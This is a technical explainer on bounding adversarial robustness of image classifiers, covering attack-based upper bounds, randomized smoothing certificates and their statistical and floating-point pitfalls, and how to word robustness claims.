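An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Both bounds need extra care with a nondeterministic defence, because they depend on random draws and apply to only one way of scoring.

### What an attack proves

A single adversarial example proves that a deterministic classifier is not robust on the picture it was made from. If an attack breaks 47 of 100 test pictures, robust accuracy on those 100 is at most 53%, no matter how the attack found its examples. Statistics are necessary only to extend the claim to other pictures.

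For a nondeterministic defence, let $B(x_j)$ be the set of permitted alterations of picture $x_j$. The single-try robustness against the best possible attack is

$$R_1^* = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_j)} p_c(x').$$

An attack finds some picture $x'_j$ in each set, and $p_c(x'_j)$ can't be below the minimum over that set. The average of $p_c(x'_j)$ is therefore an upper bound on $R_1^*$. The evaluator has to estimate this average from fresh draws, so the estimate can fall below $R_1^*$ by chance. The upper end of a confidence interval is the safe figure to quote as a bound.

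N-try robustness can't exceed single-try robustness, or majority-vote robustness over the same number of draws, so an upper bound on either of those also applies to N-try robustness. An upper bound on N-try robustness may not apply to the other two. For example, single-try robustness can be 90% when ten-try robustness is 35%.

Counting errors that occur during the search invalidates the bound on single-try robustness. In the earlier example of an attack that changed nothing, the 37% bounds only the chance of surviving 100 tries.

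### A cautious score is not a lower bound

A score that counts every abstention and every chance error against the defence is cautious only about the pictures that this attack found, so it is not a lower bound on robustness, although some evaluators treat it as one. Suppose a weak attack leaves $p_c = 0.99$ on every picture. Requiring ten correct draws lowers the score from 99% to 90%. If a better attack could reduce $p_c$ to 0.2, the true single-try robustness would be at most 20%, far below 90%.

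A strict scoring rule can do little to make up for a weak attack, as the random resizing defence of 2018 shows. Athalye and colleagues' better attack broke that defence completely, even under a scoring rule that favoured it.

A real lower bound has to cover every permitted alteration, including those that nobody has tried, so it requires a proof.

### How randomized smoothing certifies a picture

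Randomized smoothing comes with such a proof. It concerns an ideal classifier that takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common class. Nobody can run this classifier, but a finite sample of copies reveals enough about it. Cohen and colleagues certify its answer on a picture $x$ in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a small number of copies, usually 100. Classify them all and take the most common class as a guess.
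2. Classify a much larger number $n$ of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets the guessed class. The limit may be too high with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

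Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. The second step needs new copies because the class that came first in the small sample may have done so by chance. An evaluator needs new draws to score a chosen adversarial example for the same reason. If the first step guessed the wrong class, that class will usually get less than half of the large sample, and the procedure will abstain.

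The limit in the third step is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. If $k$ of the $n$ copies get the guessed class, the limit is the probability of that class at which a count of $k$ or more would occur with chance exactly $\alpha$. At any smaller probability, the chance of such a count would be below $\alpha$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a ship image get the label "ship". The lower limit is then 0.989, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is 2.29. The radius is $0.5 \times 2.29$, or about 1.14, and the certificate covers every alteration with a smaller L2 size.

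The number of copies caps the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower confidence limit $p$ solves $p^n = \alpha$, so $p = \alpha^{1/n}$.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest radius at $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

For this reason, the share of pictures that a smoothed classifier can certify drops abruptly to zero at some radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies, no picture can be certified at a radius above 0.95. At this noise level, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of the CIFAR-10 test set at a radius of 0.75 and 0% at 1.0. More noise raises the maximum radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. With $\sigma = 1$, they certified 22% at a radius of 1.0, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 77% to 47%.

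### Why the radius holds

The proof assumes only that the base classifier, the network that labels the noisy copies of $x$, is correct with probability at least $p$. Of all the networks that meet this condition, the one most affected by an alteration $\delta$ has all its errors on the side towards which the attacker moves the picture. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to $\delta$, and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. Cohen and colleagues proved this with a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests.

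Moving the picture by $\|\delta\|$ brings it closer to that boundary by the same distance. A noisy copy of the altered picture therefore gets the right class with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the class keeps its majority anywhere within the radius.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because a worst-case network with the same $p$ fails just outside the certified radius. A real network may be robust much further out. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every distance, although the formula certifies a radius close to zero. A missing certificate is therefore no evidence that an adversarial example exists.

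### What the error allowance covers

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the procedure either abstains or returns a class and radius such that the ideal classifier gives that class everywhere within the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover whether that class is the true one, so the evaluator checks it against the test label.

The allowance applies to each picture separately. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 pictures, the evaluator should expect up to ten false certificates, and can't tell which they are. Cohen and colleagues show how to turn the individual certificates into a bound for the whole test set. If $Y$ of $S$ pictures get the right class and a sufficient radius, then with probability at least $1-\rho$, the true share of such pictures is at least

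$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{Y}{S} - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{S}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3S}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10, they certified 43% of the 10,000 test pictures at a radius of 0.5. With $\rho = 0.001$, the formula gives a lower bound of 42.8%. For ImageNet, they certified 49% of only 500 pictures at the same radius, and the bound is 48.0%. Both bounds apply only to the pictures tested. A claim about pictures in general also needs a confidence interval that accounts for the sampling of the test set.

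The formula assumes that certificates fail independently. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that an evaluator can save time by generating one set of noise and using it for every picture. Each certificate remains valid, but one unlucky set could produce many false certificates at once. The formula for the test set therefore no longer applies, although the expected number of false certificates is still at most ten in 10,000.

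To be 95% confident that all 10,000 certificates hold at once, an evaluator can set $\alpha$ to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. In the ship example, this shortens the radius by less than 1%, so there is little reason to settle for the weaker claim.

Repeating the procedure can also use up the allowance. If the radius is too small, the evaluator may want to try again with another 100,000 copies. Keeping the best of ten attempts raises the risk of a false certificate from 0.1% to as much as 1%. Repeated tries help the defence here, just as they help a persistent attacker. Voráček notes that after one failed test the evaluator has already used all of $\alpha$ and can't carry out another. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. One of his constructions updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, $2^k$, and allots $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ to each update, for a total of $\alpha$.

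Voráček also found that the Clopper-Pearson limit can be wrong less often than the permitted rate $\alpha$. With 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit cannot exceed 0.933, so it is never wrong when the true probability is higher. To make the error rate exactly $\alpha$, he draws a random number $W$ between 0 and 1 and uses it to adjust the limit. When all the copies agree, the limit rises from $\alpha^{1/n}$ to $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies and $W = 0.5$, the largest radius grows from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. He proved that no other valid interval is better, but the evaluator must draw $W$ only once, since redrawing it until the radius looks good would void the guarantee. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) continues the work on estimating the radius.

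### What the deployed classifier can still get wrong

A real system classifies far fewer noisy copies than the certification procedure does. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies $n$ copies and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that uneven. If the p-value is at most $\alpha$, it returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, two classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the leading class needs at least 67 votes.

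This procedure returns a class other than the ideal classifier's with probability at most $\alpha$ per query. No such limit applies to abstentions, which an attacker can cause within the certified radius. The table continues the ship example, assuming the worst-case network and a single rival class.

| L2 size of the alteration | Noisy copies classified correctly | Right answer with 100 copies | Right answer with 1,000 copies |
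|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 1.14 | 50.4% | under 1% | under 1% |

At size 1.0, the 100-copy system could abstain 85% of the time on a picture certified up to 1.14. So if abstentions count as errors, certified accuracy is not a lower bound on the deployed system's robust accuracy.

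Cohen and colleagues mention certifying a smaller radius within which the top class stays well ahead. To guarantee that at least 80% of copies are correct, the evaluator can use the formula above and subtract $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ from the radius, which leaves 0.72 in the example. For perturbations up to that size, a prediction from 100 copies is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Repeated tries add to the risk. Just inside the certified radius, a 100-copy prediction could name the wrong class about 0.04% of the time. An attacker with 1,000 tries would then have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that takes a plain vote and never abstains is much weaker. With 101 copies and an alteration of size 1.0, it could be wrong 0.9% of the time, which would give the attacker a 61% chance of success within 100 tries. The certificate is therefore consistent with Lucas and colleagues'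 finding that a smoothed classifier loses accuracy as an attacker resends a picture.

### Why a fixed seed voids the guarantee

Both procedures rely on noise that is independent of how the picture was chosen. If the system reuses the same 100 noise patterns for every query, an attacker who knows them can look for an alteration that makes most of those 100 noisy copies fail. Lucas and colleagues explain that the fixed copies are then no longer a valid random sample of the classes around the picture. The theorem about the ideal classifier still holds, but the deployed classifier may differ from the ideal one on exactly the pictures the attacker selects.

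Reusing noise across a test set, as Voráček and Hein suggest, doesn't have this problem, because nobody chose the test pictures based on the noise. In a deployed system, reusing noise is safe only while the attacker can't learn the noise or adapt to it through queries.

Lucas and colleagues' attacks gained nothing from knowing the seed, but that result covers only one kind of attack. Once the defender fixes the seed, they have an upper bound on robustness but no longer have a lower bound.

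### A bound for defences that answer after one draw

The formula behind the certificate also gives a lower bound for a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a picture once and answers immediately. If noisy copies of the original are correct with probability at least $p$, a single draw on any alteration up to size $\varepsilon$ is correct with probability at least

$$q = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

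With $p = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = \sigma$, this is $\Phi(2.326 - 1)$, or 0.908. If the defence draws fresh noise for each try, all $N$ tries are correct with probability at least $q^N$. This holds even if the attacker changes the picture between tries, because the bound covers every alteration within the limit.

| Size of the alteration | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 0.5σ | 96.6% | 71% |
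| σ | 90.8% | 38% |
| 1.5σ | 79.6% | 10% |
| 2σ | 62.8% | 1% |

The ideal vote on the same picture would be certified up to 2.33σ, but the guarantee for ten single draws almost disappears well before that distance. Quoting a smoothing radius for a system that answers after one draw therefore greatly overstates the robustness that has been proved.

To bound single-try robustness on a test set, the evaluator computes $q$ for every picture and averages the results. The evaluator knows the true class, so $p$ should be the lower limit for that class, and the guessing step is unnecessary. The average also includes pictures with $p$ below one half, which have a low $q$. False limits can raise the average by no more than the share of pictures that have them, and that share is expected to be at most $\alpha$.

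The bound even applies to DiffPure, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the steps after the noise to be random too. As Kassis and colleagues describe it, purification first multiplies the picture by $\sqrt{a}$, for some $a$ below 1, and adds noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{1-a}$. This is the same as adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-a)/a}$ to the original picture and multiplying the result by $\sqrt{a}$.

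However, the bound is useless at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. Even with $p = 0.99$, guaranteeing that half of the draws are correct would require noise of 0.75, which is three quarters of the full brightness range.

### Rounding errors and false certificates

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports a search for adversarial examples that fall inside a certified radius because of rounding errors. The researchers started with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, so the attack should never succeed. It succeeded against about half of their randomly generated classifiers when they measured the size of the alteration with ordinary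 software, and against about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on that size.

A verifier that proves the robustness of small neural networks approved 1,531 of 9,671 alterations already shown to fool the network it was checking. For one image of a digit, the certified radius and the size of the successful alteration differed only in the thirteenth decimal place. An error this small rarely matters in practice, but it disproves the claim as stated. Computing the radius with intervals that always round outwards removed the problem for linear classifiers.

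Jin and colleagues' result for randomized smoothing is less convincing. They reported success rates of up to 21.11% on certified digits, but they judged each success by a bare majority vote over noisy copies and tried 1,000 candidates per picture. Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce the result and suspect that some of the successes were lucky draws. The results support this suspicion, because success at the highest noise level fell from 21.11% with votes over 100 copies to 4.79% with votes over 10,000. A smaller sample gives a more cautious radius, so with 100 copies real counterexamples should have been rarer, while lucky votes would be more common. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificate's error allowance.

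Voráček and Hein found firmer evidence that rounding can break smoothing. They built a classifier to exploit rounding, with a single brightness value as its input. Because of rounding, adding noise to 210/255 can produce only some of the numbers that a computer can store. The classifier assigns class 1 to any input that could be one of these numbers. Every noisy copy of 210/255 gets class 1, so the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 get class 1, so the smoothed classifier assigns 0 to the other class, although it is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82.

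Extending the trick to the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, sorted into two groups of classes, produced a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3. Yet every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use the trick to pass an inspection on a known test set.

The remedy rounds each noisy picture to a fixed grid and draws the rounded noise from an exactly computed distribution. With reused noise, certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, against 9.82 for the standard method. Certified accuracy barely changed for ordinary networks. At a noise level of 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, for instance, the two methods' accuracies were 60.0% and 60.2%. Past certificates for honestly trained networks are therefore probably sound, but an inspector should still require the corrected procedure.

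### Are certificates worth their cost?

Kassis and colleagues leave certified defences out of their study of purification. They object that the guarantees hold only for small L2 changes, that each image needs thousands of noisy copies, and that an attacker can exceed the certified radius with changes people don't notice.

The first objection is right for the limits that most attack papers use. Covering an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified 14% of the images at 1.5. On ImageNet, with images 224 pixels across, a limit of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, and they certified 12% at 3.0. Later methods have improved on these 2019 figures, but the required radius still grows with the number of pixels. The bound is informative for an L2 limit of 0.5, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses for CIFAR-10 and at which Cohen and colleagues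 certified 43%.

Certification time depends on the defence and the method. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture with an ordinary network. Purifiers are much slower. At the speed Kassis and colleagues report for DiffPure, 100,000 purifications would take nearly six hours per picture, or about four months for 512 pictures. But an evaluator who only wants to know whether each picture meets one chosen radius can stop early. In Voráček's tests, the betting method needed 2,130 copies on average at a radius of 2. If DiffPure needed about as many, 512 pictures would take less than three days, while Du and colleagues' attack took nine days for 510.

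Certification also adds computing time mainly during evaluation. Once deployed, the system needs only enough noisy copies of a picture to classify it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify a picture but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 copies.

The third objection is also correct, and a certificate could answer it only with a proof for the wider set of alterations. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack lies outside any small pixel-based limit. Within the limit, however, only a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. DiffPure's single-draw figure fell from 71% to the high forties as attacks improved, whereas a correctly computed certificate can't fall this way, apart from the allowance $\alpha$.

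A lower bound also makes it possible to prove that one defence is more robust than another. Cohen and colleagues attacked an undefended network to get an upper bound on its robust accuracy, then showed that the certified accuracy of their smoothed classifiers was well above it. Two upper bounds can't show which defence is more robust, because a better attack might lower either one. A defence also isn't necessarily more robust because its upper bound is higher than another's lower bound. Du and colleagues' attack left DiffPure with 70% single-draw accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues certified 43% at that radius. DiffPure may be more or less robust than the smoothed classifier, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below about 70%.

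### How to word each claim

A correct claim names the system, the score, the permitted alterations and the source of any uncertainty. The results in the following sentences are invented, except those for the certified test set, which come from Cohen and colleagues.

- **An attack on a deterministic classifier:** "The attack left 5,300 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly classified, so robust accuracy on this test set is at most 53% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255."
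- **An attack on a nondeterministic defence:** "The defence classified 240 of 512 randomly chosen, attacked pictures correctly on one fresh draw each. With 95% confidence, its single-try robustness at this limit is at most 51% for pictures of this kind."
- **A strict score:** "Counting abstentions as errors, the defence gave ten correct answers in a row on 30% of the attacked pictures. A stronger attack could lower this figure."
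- **A certified test set:** "With 99.9% confidence, the ideal smoothed classifier is correct on at least 42.8% of these 10,000 pictures under every alteration with an L2 size below 0.5. The deployed version uses 100 noisy copies and may abstain or make errors within that distance."
- **A single-draw guarantee:** "With 99.9% confidence, each fresh draw on this picture is correct with probability at least 90.8%, whichever alteration with an L2 size of up to 0.5 the attacker chooses."
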